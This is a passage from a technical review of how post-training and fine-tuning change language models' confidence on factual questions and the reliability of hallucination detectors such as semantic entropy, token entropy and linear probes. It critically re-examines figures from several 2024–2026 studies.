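The multiples are calculated from very small base-model counts, which differ between the paper's tables. The Llama 3.1 base model has 38, 23 or 63 near-certain errors, depending on the table. For Qwen3 8B, the main comparison shows a rise from 50 to 1,768, while the breakdown by dataset shows a rise from 92 to 924. Qwen3 8B therefore has the largest increase in the first table and one of the smallest in the second. Both tables show at least a tenfold rise for every model, so the increase seems real, but the exact multiples aren't very reliable.

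The evidence for the fall in accuracy is weaker, because in the breakdown by dataset every tuned model is more accurate than its base version. Mistral 7B, for example, rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The paper does not explain the contradiction.

The grading method could be part of the reason. A program removed openings such as "Sure, the answer is" from each answer, then searched for a known name of the right entity. It accepted a right name inside a full sentence, so it did not penalise all chat-style answers. But it failed answers that used an unlisted nickname or reached the length limit before giving the name. Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, hit a 32-token limit on about half of its answers.

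Two annotators checked 500 near-certain errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong answers, which is good evidence that the counts of near-certain errors are accurate. But they checked no answers with confidence below 0.95, where most of the errors lie, so the audit can't show whether grading mistakes lowered the tuned models' measured accuracy.

Length also distorts the confidence measure. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and the rest have 0.99, a three-token answer has a length-corrected probability of 0.66, while a forty-token sentence has 0.96. The longer answer counts as near-certain even if the 0.3 token is the one that names the answer.

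### From base model to RLVR

The researchers followed near-certain answers through the training stages of the Llama 3.1 8B version of Tülu 3. They also measured the first token's entropy and its margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

| | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
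|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

A margin of M makes the top token e^M times as likely as the runner-up, so the typical odds between the two rose from about 3.5 to 1 to 7.6 to 1. SFT accounted for nearly half of the fall in entropy, while DPO produced the largest rise in margin. RLVR, the last stage, added 231 near-certain errors to the 621 present after DPO. Luo and colleagues had found that RLVR caused almost no change in calibration error on medical exam questions for the same family of models. The two results are compatible, because an average can stay the same while the number of extreme errors grows.

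Answers in this lineage averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage, so length can't explain the trend. The study's other lineage, from Mistral 7B to Zephyr, is harder to interpret because its answers grew from about 3 tokens to about 11 after SFT and to between 29 and 41 after DPO. Near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. In the SFT model's short sentences, ordinary uncertainty about words like "the" pulled the average below 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). In Zephyr's longer answers, the averaging may hide doubt about the fact.

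The researchers propose first-token entropy as a measure that doesn't depend on length. In the Mistral lineage, it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that tuned models usually open with conversational words such as "Certainly" or "Sure". If a model answers in sentences, low first-token entropy may only mean that it always opens the same way.

### What the chat template adds

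To separate training from formatting, the researchers ran three of the tuned models without their chat templates:

| | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They attribute most of the near-certain errors to the trained weights, but the table shows that the template matters at least as much. Without the template, 51% of the excess over the base model remains for Mistral, 34% for Qwen3 and only 15% for Llama 3. Training clearly matters too, since even the smallest remaining increase is fourfold. On multiple-choice questions, the template contributed only a small part of the rise in calibration error.

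The comparison is also less controlled than the paper suggests. The base models' prompts included an instruction and two example questions with answers before each question, while the prompts for the tuned models without a template included neither. The examples could have raised or lowered the base models' confidence.

### Why DPO can keep widening the margin

Write π for the model in training, π_ref for a frozen copy of the starting model, and y_w and y_l for the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt x. The DPO loss on one pair is

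$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where β is a constant, often 0.1. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is negative for every finite Δ. A wider gap between the two answers always lowers the loss, so the loss itself never tells training to stop. The push does weaken quickly. The factor σ(−βΔ) is 0.5 at the start and 0.018 once βΔ reaches 4.

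The argument also holds only if preferences never conflict. If annotators chose the same answer only 60% of the time, the loss would be lowest at a finite gap, where σ(βΔ) equals 0.6. Preference datasets usually contain each pair only once, so conflicting labels rarely limit the gap.

Training that widens the gap between two answers can also make the model highly confident in a third. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the gap can widen while both answers lose probability, because the training objective does not control where that probability goes. Much of it goes to answers that were already likely, which the paper calls the squeezing effect. *MaPPO* (2025) describes this effect as draining probability from every answer except the one the model is most confident in.

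Suppose a model gives four candidate answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers that answer's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer's logit rises most. One step of size 2 changes the probabilities to 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 and 0.004. The most likely answer gains 0.14, but the rejected answer had only 0.05 to lose. The rest comes from the second and third answers, which become less likely even though training did not reject them. If the most likely answer is wrong, the model is now more confident in a wrong answer.

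*SPS* (2026) derives the same effect for reinforcement learning that lowers the probability of unlikely answers, which may be why near-certain errors kept rising under RLVR. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is worst when the rejected answers come from another source and the model would almost never have written them. The paper proposes training the model on those answers first, so that they are less unlikely when DPO begins.

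### A ceiling on the margin

*The Alignment Paradox* proposes a different repair, which removes the incentive once the gap is wide enough:

$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M_{max})\bigr),\qquad M_{max}=3.8\,e^{-H/\log|V|}$$

H is the starting model's entropy over the first token and |V| is the size of its vocabulary. Above the ceiling the loss is flat, so the pair no longer affects training. The formula lowers the ceiling slightly where the starting model was unsure. With Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, an entropy of 2 lowers it from 3.8 to 3.1. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, there were 153 near-certain errors with ordinary DPO, 142 with a fixed ceiling, and between 138 and 143 with nine versions of the varying ceiling. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a ceiling rather than from varying it.

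The main test started from the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which made 1,615 near-certain errors under the prompts used there. The researchers trained it on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten epochs (passes through the data):

| | Ordinary DPO | With ceiling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| After 3 epochs | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| After 8 epochs | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
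| After 10 epochs | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The headline 35% reduction is relative to a model that eight epochs of DPO had made worse. Its accuracy had dropped to 43.8%, compared with 47.6% with the ceiling. Zephyr's developers used a single epoch, and in this experiment ordinary DPO had added only 15 near-certain errors by that point. The ceiling is useful protection against overtraining, but it removed few of the near-certain errors the model started with. Calibration also worsened even with the ceiling, as ECE rose from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten.

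The ceiling may be more useful for monitoring. Among near-certain answers, final-layer entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 in the starting model, 0.62 after ordinary DPO and 0.78 after DPO with the ceiling. Agreement between samples had AUROCs of 0.54, 0.51 and 0.66 for the same three models. Each model has its own set of near-certain answers, so part of the difference may come from which answers were included.

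### Where in the network the confidence appears

The researchers also examined the models with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's hidden state to show which token that layer would predict. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the margin between the top two tokens stayed below 0.3 up to layer 26, then rose above 4 within about three layers. Near-certain wrong answers settled on their final token at layer 28.4 on average, compared with layer 27.3 for near-certain right answers.

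This late surge also occurs in the base model, where near-certain errors settled at layer 27.9. The test included only answers that ended at 0.95 or higher, so every group had to finish with a large margin. It locates where a confident prediction forms, and post-training mainly changed how many wrong answers reached that threshold.

Earlier layers can still contain a warning when the surge comes late. An appendix reports that entropy at layer 16 was already much lower in the tuned model than in the base model. Linear probes at that layer distinguished near-certain right answers from near-certain wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, even after ten epochs of ordinary DPO. The logit lens can miss such information because it reads a middle layer as if it were the last.

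When the fact was well known, the models often still ranked the right answer highly. On TriviaQA, the right answer's first token was among the top five in 46% of Mistral's near-certain errors and 56% of Qwen3's. One model gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987, although the right answer, Regina, had ranked second at a middle layer. On the more obscure PopQA questions, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen3, which looks more like missing knowledge.

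### Can agreement between samples still catch errors?

*The Alignment Paradox* states that the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, which would make a leading error monitor useless after post-training. But no table supports these two figures. The closest published values are the near-chance AUROCs for agreement between samples, and those cover only near-certain answers. If 0.78 covers all of a base model's answers and 0.51 covers only a tuned model's near-certain ones, the comparison exaggerates the loss.

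The study's counts make a fall that large implausible for answers as a whole. Near-certain errors are 10.5% of all errors for the tuned Mistral 7B. If semantic entropy did no better than guessing on those errors but still reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be 0.75. To fall to 0.51, it would have to fail on ordinary errors too.

Evidence from other tuned models suggests that post-training causes a moderate loss in error detection rather than a collapse. Cox and colleagues measured a drop of 0.08 to 0.10 for Llama 2. In all four tuned models that Tan and colleagues tested, semantic entropy failed only on errors repeated in every sample and still scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the rest. A test limited to near-certain answers would mostly cover these repeated errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, 68% of Mistral's near-certain errors came back unchanged on resampling.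 Fine-tuning on a single question-answering dataset can even improve detection.

Final-layer entropy was still somewhat useful for detecting errors among near-certain answers, but answer probability did nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for Qwen3 8B. Discarding the 20% of near-certain answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest modestly, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3.

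A prompt telling Qwen3 8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed 75% of its near-certain errors, but also 35% of its near-certain right answers. That loses too many right answers for a default setting, but as a warning signal the prompt works about as well as final-layer entropy. The same prompt removed only 8% of Mistral's near-certain errors.

### Loss of variety between samples

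How often tuned models give the same answer repeatedly varies widely between models. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. The share was 1.0% for the Qwen3 14B base model and 28.5% for its tuned version, but only 5.5% for a tuned Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for a tuned Mistral 7B. For Zephyr, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3, it was only 0.5% at the end of tuning.

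The measure is sensitive to answer length and to how answers are grouped. Liu grouped answers by the pairs of adjacent letters they shared, which favours short answers. On 50 questions, the share for Qwen3 14B fell from 32% with a 40-token limit to 8% with a 200-token limit, while the base model stayed near zero. Entailment models, the usual tool for semantic entropy, put all ten answers in one group on only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions.

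Semantic entropy based on entailment had an AUROC of about 0.51 on those questions, which Liu attributes to repeated answers. But repetition can't be the main cause if more than nine questions in ten had varied answers. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so the answers may have varied in detail around the same false belief. Grading by a small language model also adds noise. Liu reports no AUROC for the base model, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training lowered it.

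Liu blames DPO for most of the collapse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, find that the training data matter as much as the method. They followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training branches on 15 tasks, with 16 samples per prompt, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes, as a percentage of the base model's variety, were:

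| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think branch was trained on reasoning from only two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct branch was trained on broader data and lost more under DPO. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left variety almost intact. Switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore any of it, so the loss comes from the weights, not the answer format.

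Less variety in a model's answers isn't always bad for a monitor, because wrong answers add variety and a model that makes fewer mistakes will repeat itself more. Agreement between samples becomes uninformative only when the wrong answers start to agree as well. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone, to separate out the loss caused by having fewer wrong answers. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from the removal of wrong answers. On instruction-following tasks, 83% remained.

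### Entropy by type of task

Token entropy also falls after tuning, though by very different amounts. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared three pairs of base and tuned models on four kinds of task, with 100 prompts per task and 100 samples per prompt. They turn entropy per token into an effective number of choices, where 2 means as uncertain as a coin toss. The table gives that number before and after tuning, with the change in total entropy over the whole output in brackets:

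| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.23 → 1.16 (−27%) | 5.31 → 1.51 (−76%) | 4.98 → 1.15 (−88%) |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 (−61%) | 4.96 → 1.27 (−61%) | 3.24 → 1.04 (−97%) |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 (−87%) | 7.80 → 2.53 (−81%) | 9.49 → 1.71 (−53%) |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 (+2%) | 8.24 → 3.07 (−64%) | 8.68 → 2.16 (+29%) |

Entropy per token fell in all twelve comparisons. Total entropy did not fall for stories in two of the models, because the tuned versions wrote longer stories. A monitor that sums entropy over an answer could therefore show a rise after tuning, while one that averages it shows a fall. The size of the drop per token also varies so much between tasks that a single new threshold is unlikely to suit all of them.

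A second result, from Cheng and colleagues, is more encouraging for token entropy. After adjusting for length and task, they found that the relationship between entropy per token and differences in meaning between samples was nearly three times as steep in tuned models as in base models. Much of a base model's entropy reflects choices of wording, and tuning appears to remove more of that than of the uncertainty about content. If the same holds for factual questions, the entropy that remains after tuning should be a better guide to errors. This would fit the higher token-probability AUROCs that Tao and colleagues found for tuned Qwen3 models. But Cheng and colleagues used no factual questions and did not grade any answers, so the link to errors is still untested.

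## Fine-tuning on one question-answering dataset

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether specialised training makes mistakes easier to spot. They fine-tuned models on a factual question-answering dataset. Before and after fine-tuning, they graded the models' answers and applied the same seven detectors and a newly fitted linear probe. They started from instruction-tuned chat models rather than base models, as most developers who adapt a released model do.

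### Nine pairs of model and dataset

Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B separately on TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google) and SQuAD (questions about a Wikipedia passage, which the prompt included). For each model and dataset, they used LoRA and two variants of it. DoRA adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, and PiSSA starts LoRA's added matrices from the main components of the original weights. Each of these runs made one pass through the training questions and changed only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They also trained all the weights in one more run for each model and dataset.

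Three detectors compare ten samples per question: semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT (which counts the samples that support the main answer) and a measure of how closely the samples are connected. Two use the probability of the answer, one with a correction for length and one without. The last two are mean token entropy and "predictive entropy", the average negative log-probability of a response. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority vote of five human annotators on 99 of 100 answers.

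Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.1 points on TriviaQA, 0.4 to 3.1 on NQ-Open and 0.1 to 1.6 on SQuAD, where the models already got about 90% right. Most AUROCs rose by more. The table gives the starting model's AUROC and the average after the three LoRA-type methods:

| | Semantic entropy | Answer probability | Mean token entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.815 → 0.864 | 0.815 → 0.880 | 0.846 → 0.826 | 0.809 → 0.855 |
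| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.701 → 0.747 | 0.698 → 0.766 | 0.730 → 0.726 | 0.753 → 0.724 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.715 → 0.774 | 0.697 → 0.710 | 0.638 → 0.693 | 0.710 → 0.755 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.832 → 0.870 | 0.813 → 0.896 | 0.832 → 0.811 | 0.856 → 0.866 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.767 → 0.776 | 0.719 → 0.788 | 0.723 → 0.684 | 0.760 → 0.743 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.667 → 0.771 | 0.668 → 0.753 | 0.656 → 0.743 | 0.736 → 0.741 |
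| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.787 → 0.882 | 0.757 → 0.869 | 0.740 → 0.778 | 0.867 → 0.867 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.705 → 0.770 | 0.679 → 0.786 | 0.668 → 0.702 | 0.775 → 0.726 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.683 → 0.755 | 0.703 → 0.732 | 0.672 → 0.741 | 0.781 → 0.755 |

The largest average gain was 14.2 points, for SelfCheckGPT with Qwen on SQuAD. Training all the weights gave a similar pattern, with gains of 5.4 to 14.2 points for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA with Llama, the gains also held at three sampling temperatures and three LoRA ranks.

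Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps detectors based on agreement and probability but does little for those based on entropy. However, mean token entropy improved for Mistral on every dataset, and predictive entropy improved in all six pairs on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. On SQuAD, two of the seven detectors got worse for Llama after PiSSA. The SQuAD figures are also imprecise, because with fewer than 200 errors among 2,000 answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of at least 0.02.

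Someone reviewing flagged answers may notice less improvement than they would expect from the AUROCs. For SelfCheckGPT with Llama on TriviaQA, AUROC rose by 1.9 points, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.794 to 0.777. Errors had become rarer, which lowers precision even when the ranking improves.

### The probe did not share the gains

After fine-tuning, probes did better for Llama on TriviaQA and SQuAD, but one to five points worse on NQ-Open for every model and every LoRA-type method. Hu and colleagues fitted a new probe to each tuned model, so an outdated probe can't explain the drop. They conclude that the output-based detectors improved for some reason other than the model encoding correctness more clearly in its hidden states.

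Fine-tuning may instead have made the sampled answers reflect more of the information about errors that the hidden states already held. Before Mistral was fine-tuned, the probe beat semantic entropy by 7 to 10 points on all three datasets, so the model's hidden states evidently held information about its errors that its sampled answers did not reveal. After fine-tuning, semantic entropy was ahead on two datasets and level on the third.

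A probe on the answer itself might not have got worse on NQ-Open after fine-tuning. This probe read the second-to-last token of the response, and fine-tuning shortened the responses, so it probably read a different part of the response in the tuned model. Orgad and colleagues found that the choice of token can change a probe's AUROC by 0.14, more than any change in the table.

### Why a uniform format could help

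Hu and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning makes the form of the answers more uniform. Suppose a chat model answers "Paris" in six samples and "Paris, on the Seine" in four. The longer answer implies the shorter one but not the reverse, so the two go into separate groups and the semantic entropy is 0.67. A model that names one city in six samples and a different city in four gets the same score. If fine-tuning teaches the model to give only the name, the first case drops to zero and the second stays at 0.67, so the score now distinguishes them.

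Uneven length also distorts plain answer probability, because this measure makes longer answers look more doubtful. If fine-tuning removes this distortion, plain probability should improve more than length-corrected probability. The results fit this explanation well. Plain probability improved more in all six pairs on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the standard deviation of Llama's answer lengths fell by almost two thirds. On SQuAD, where that standard deviation fell by only a third, length-corrected probability improved about as much as plain probability or more.

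Hu and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training, by adding five or ten examples of short answers to Llama's prompt. Each cell gives the standard deviation of answer length in tokens, followed by the AUROC of semantic entropy:

| | Starting model | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.3, 0.815 | 4.4, 0.807 | 1.6, 0.864 |
| NQ-Open | 5.0, 0.701 | 9.0, 0.675 | 1.8, 0.747 |
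| SQuAD | 4.7, 0.715 | 2.4, 0.767 | 3.1, 0.774 |

On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, prompting reproduced neither the drop in variability nor the gains in detection. On SQuAD it reproduced both, and it raised the AUROC of answer probability to 0.744, above the 0.710 that fine-tuning reached. The abstract states the negative result without the SQuAD exception. The main text acknowledges the exception and explains that SQuAD's answers appear word for word in the passage, so a few examples are enough to make the model copy them uniformly.

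The control shows that seeing some examples is not enough to improve detection. It does not show that improvement requires changing the weights, because on the other two datasets the prompt failed to produce the format. On NQ-Open, prompting shortened the average answer only from 11.9 tokens to 10.9, while fine-tuning shortened it to about 5.3. The longest prompted answer on that dataset had 39 tokens and the longest original answer had 20, so the two runs may also have had different length limits.

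The measure of variety is also indirect. Hu and colleagues calculated the spread of lengths across the test questions, whereas semantic entropy compares ten answers to the same question. The size of the effect doesn't follow the measure closely either, since SQuAD had the smallest drop in spread and the largest gain in semantic entropy for Llama. A better test would shorten each of the starting model's sampled answers to just the name or date before comparing them. If the starting model's AUROC then matched the tuned model's, format would account for the whole gain.

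Fewer refusals could be another reason AUROC rose, but they don't explain every gain. Llama declined to answer 106 of the 1,805 NQ-Open questions before fine-tuning and at most three afterwards. Hu and colleagues left refusals out of the scoring, so the tuned model was scored on some hard questions that the starting model had skipped, and obvious errors on those would raise its AUROC. But Mistral refused only one TriviaQA question before fine-tuning, and its AUROC with semantic entropy still rose by almost 10 points on that dataset. The loss of refusals matters more because it removes a warning that any user can read.

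### How far the result extends

All of these tests used questions from the dataset the model had trained on, and the largest model had seven billion parameters. The tests also don't show how well a threshold chosen before fine-tuning would work afterward. To count confident errors, Hu and colleagues split each model's answers at that model's own median uncertainty. For Llama on NQ-Open, 34.7% of wrong answers fell in the more confident half by answer probability, and fine-tuning lowered that share by at most about five points, to roughly 30%.

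*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) seems to contradict the gains. It tests twelve confidence scores on six models before and after supervised fine-tuning on translation into Afrikaans, SQuAD and grade-school maths. Its measure discards the least confident answers first and tracks the quality of the rest. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and dataset and better in 104, so the paper concludes that nobody can predict the direction of the change.

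The near-even split appears to be an artifact of the scores' signs. For BART, an older and smaller model, the measure changed on SQuAD by +0.626 for token probability and −0.638 for token entropy. The two changes are nearly equal and opposite in all 18 combinations of model and task. High probability means confidence and high entropy means doubt, so this pattern would appear if the entropy scores were ranked without being reversed. Five of the twelve scores mostly move with probability and seven with entropy, so the count would be close to even whatever effect fine-tuning had.

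The results for token probability alone are more consistent. Its ranking improved for all six models on SQuAD and for five on translation, but got worse for four on maths. *Confident in a Confidence Score* therefore agrees with Hu and colleagues on question answering, but its maths results suggest that the same gains may not appear on other tasks.

### Training a model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, have the opposite concern, that answers vary too little. They drew ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, and all ten were identical for about 12% of the wrong answers. Their plot of token entropy after ordinary SFT on SQuAD also shows that the values for right and wrong answers overlap substantially.

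This result can be true alongside Hu and colleagues' finding that token entropy became a better detector on SQuAD. After fine-tuning, token entropy had an AUROC of about 0.73 in Hu and colleagues' SQuAD tests. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC share two thirds of their area, so a plot would show heavy overlap. Li and colleagues give no AUROC for token entropy that would show whether the results conflict. The tasks probably differed too, because their models got only about 27% of SQuAD questions right, which suggests that they answered without the passage.

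Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in both studies. Li and colleagues found that ordinary SFT raised it in eight of nine model-dataset pairs, though by less than Hu and colleagues had found.

Their remedy is to train on varied wordings of the right answer. For each question, a language model writes up to nine paraphrases of the reference answer at rising temperatures, and a second check discards the whole set if any two disagree in meaning. SFT then gives every paraphrase equal weight, so the model has no reason to settle on a single wording. In the DPO version, each response is a list of answers. The preferred list contains varied paraphrases and the rejected list contains near-copies. The averages over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets were:

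| | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.712 | 40.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| Varied SFT | 0.749 | 38.6% |
| Varied DPO | 0.746 | 41.0% |
| Varied SFT, then DPO | 0.761 | 38.5% |

Every accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, so each test probably used 400 questions. With that many questions, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.026, so the small gain from ordinary to varied SFT could be chance. The improvement over the starting models is better supported. Varied DPO looks like the most attractive option because it added more than three points of AUROC without lowering average accuracy.

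One example shows the intended effect. Asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, a model answered "Orange" nine times out of nine, but the right answer is white. After varied training, its answers included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white, so semantic entropy could flag the question. Right answers also became more varied, but mostly in wording. Nine answers of "Water" to a question about electrolysis turned into nine phrases about water, some clumsier than the original.

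Li and colleagues do not explain why fine-tuning on paraphrases of right answers should make wrong answers vary in meaning. A plausible reason is that when the model doesn't know the answer, opening its response with different words leads it to a different guess, whereas it can word a fact it knows in different ways without changing the meaning. Sampling more randomly from the untuned model helped less than fine-tuning in most of their comparisons, but those comparisons used the best of several fine-tuned versions.

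They also report that varied SFT reduced the share of errors that semantic entropy missed, at a threshold that lets 80% of right answers pass. On NQ-Open the share was 33.7% before and 19.0% after, and on SQuAD it dropped by about eight points to 22.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. A detector that misses 19% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of right answers would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.80, but the best NQ-Open result in the main comparison is 0.752.

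So one study attributes its gains to less variety and the other to more. Detection depends on the difference in variety between right and wrong answers. A uniform format removes wording differences that made right answers look uncertain, and training on paraphrases adds variety to wrong answers that had looked certain. Training on paraphrases can backfire on open questions. On NQ-Open, Li and colleagues found answers that were still right after varied training but that semantic entropy split into several groups, because the question allowed more than one reasonable answer.

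### Facts that are new to the model

A fine-tuning dataset also contains facts that the model doesn't know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns such facts. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2 each question many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

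The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$accuracy=36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U$$

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has learned the known half and 36.4% once it has learned both halves.

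Most of the loss of accuracy comes late in training. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, but 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Over the same period, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. When they used an equal mixture of known and unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know", the late drop disappeared. The model then answered between 56% and 59% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

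Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and traced it to interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model may start to place Milan there too. In their account, a training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

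$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\times\langle k_{new},\,k_{old}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the output directions of answer y and the new answer, and ū is the average direction of the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how much the internal vectors for the two subjects overlap. A million new facts about city-like names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, compared with at most four points for a million facts about random codes.

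Penalizing the model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself cut the usual drop on old facts from about 15 points to 2. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, because the model then learned just 1% of the new ones. The LoRA-type runs by Hu and colleagues trained only those layers and made a single pass, so they probably taught the models a format and very few facts. Their gains may not carry over to longer training meant to add knowledge.

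It is less clear whether errors caused by new facts are easy to detect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which would make the model look confident in such errors. In Kaplan and colleagues' account, a model loses a fact when a rival answer's score passes the right one's. Many lost facts may therefore be near ties, which a probability monitor could still flag, but they did not measure confidence.

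Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained for four passes at five times the learning rate of Hu and colleagues, and ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 4 to 14 points, as one would expect if the models had learned unfamiliar facts. But the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed level for two models and rose from 0.732 to 0.803 for the third. The added errors were apparently no harder to detect than the old ones, though nobody checked whether unfamiliar facts had caused them.

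Fine-tuning a model on facts it already knows may make its mistakes harder to detect. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions whose answers it either knew or did not know. With known answers, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, until average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown answers, confidence and accuracy rose together, and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was wider. The AUROC was 0.77 with known answers and 0.85 with unknown ones, though Wang and colleagues present these figures as a test of detecting unfamiliar inputs, which may not be the same as detecting errors.

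Filtering out unknown facts to protect accuracy may therefore leave a developer with the data that most inflates the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues propose keeping all the data and penalizing overconfidence, for example with label smoothing, only on examples the model already predicts well. Their method cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 57% on average compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

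Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to decline unanswerable questions without removing the internal signal that identifies them. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a question-answering dataset, and the model then declined questions with no valid answer far less often. New linear probes on the tuned model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer, and 60 steps of further training restored much of the lost behaviour. Success at detecting unanswerable questions does not guarantee success at detecting wrong answers to ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues tested probes for wrong answers, and on NQ-Open these got worse after every LoRA-type run.

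## Medical and other specialist models

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their own models, so they could test each one before and after. Researchers who study a ready-made medical or scientific model must find a general model to compare it with, and what they learn depends on how well the two match. One of the closest matches is between two versions of Llama 3.1.

### A medical version of Llama 3.1

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, which another group fine-tuned on medical text. They tested both on two tasks using terms from patients' records. In the first, each model saw a term in its original sentence and chose its definition from five similar ones. In the second, each model judged whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the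 terms in the second task were jargon.

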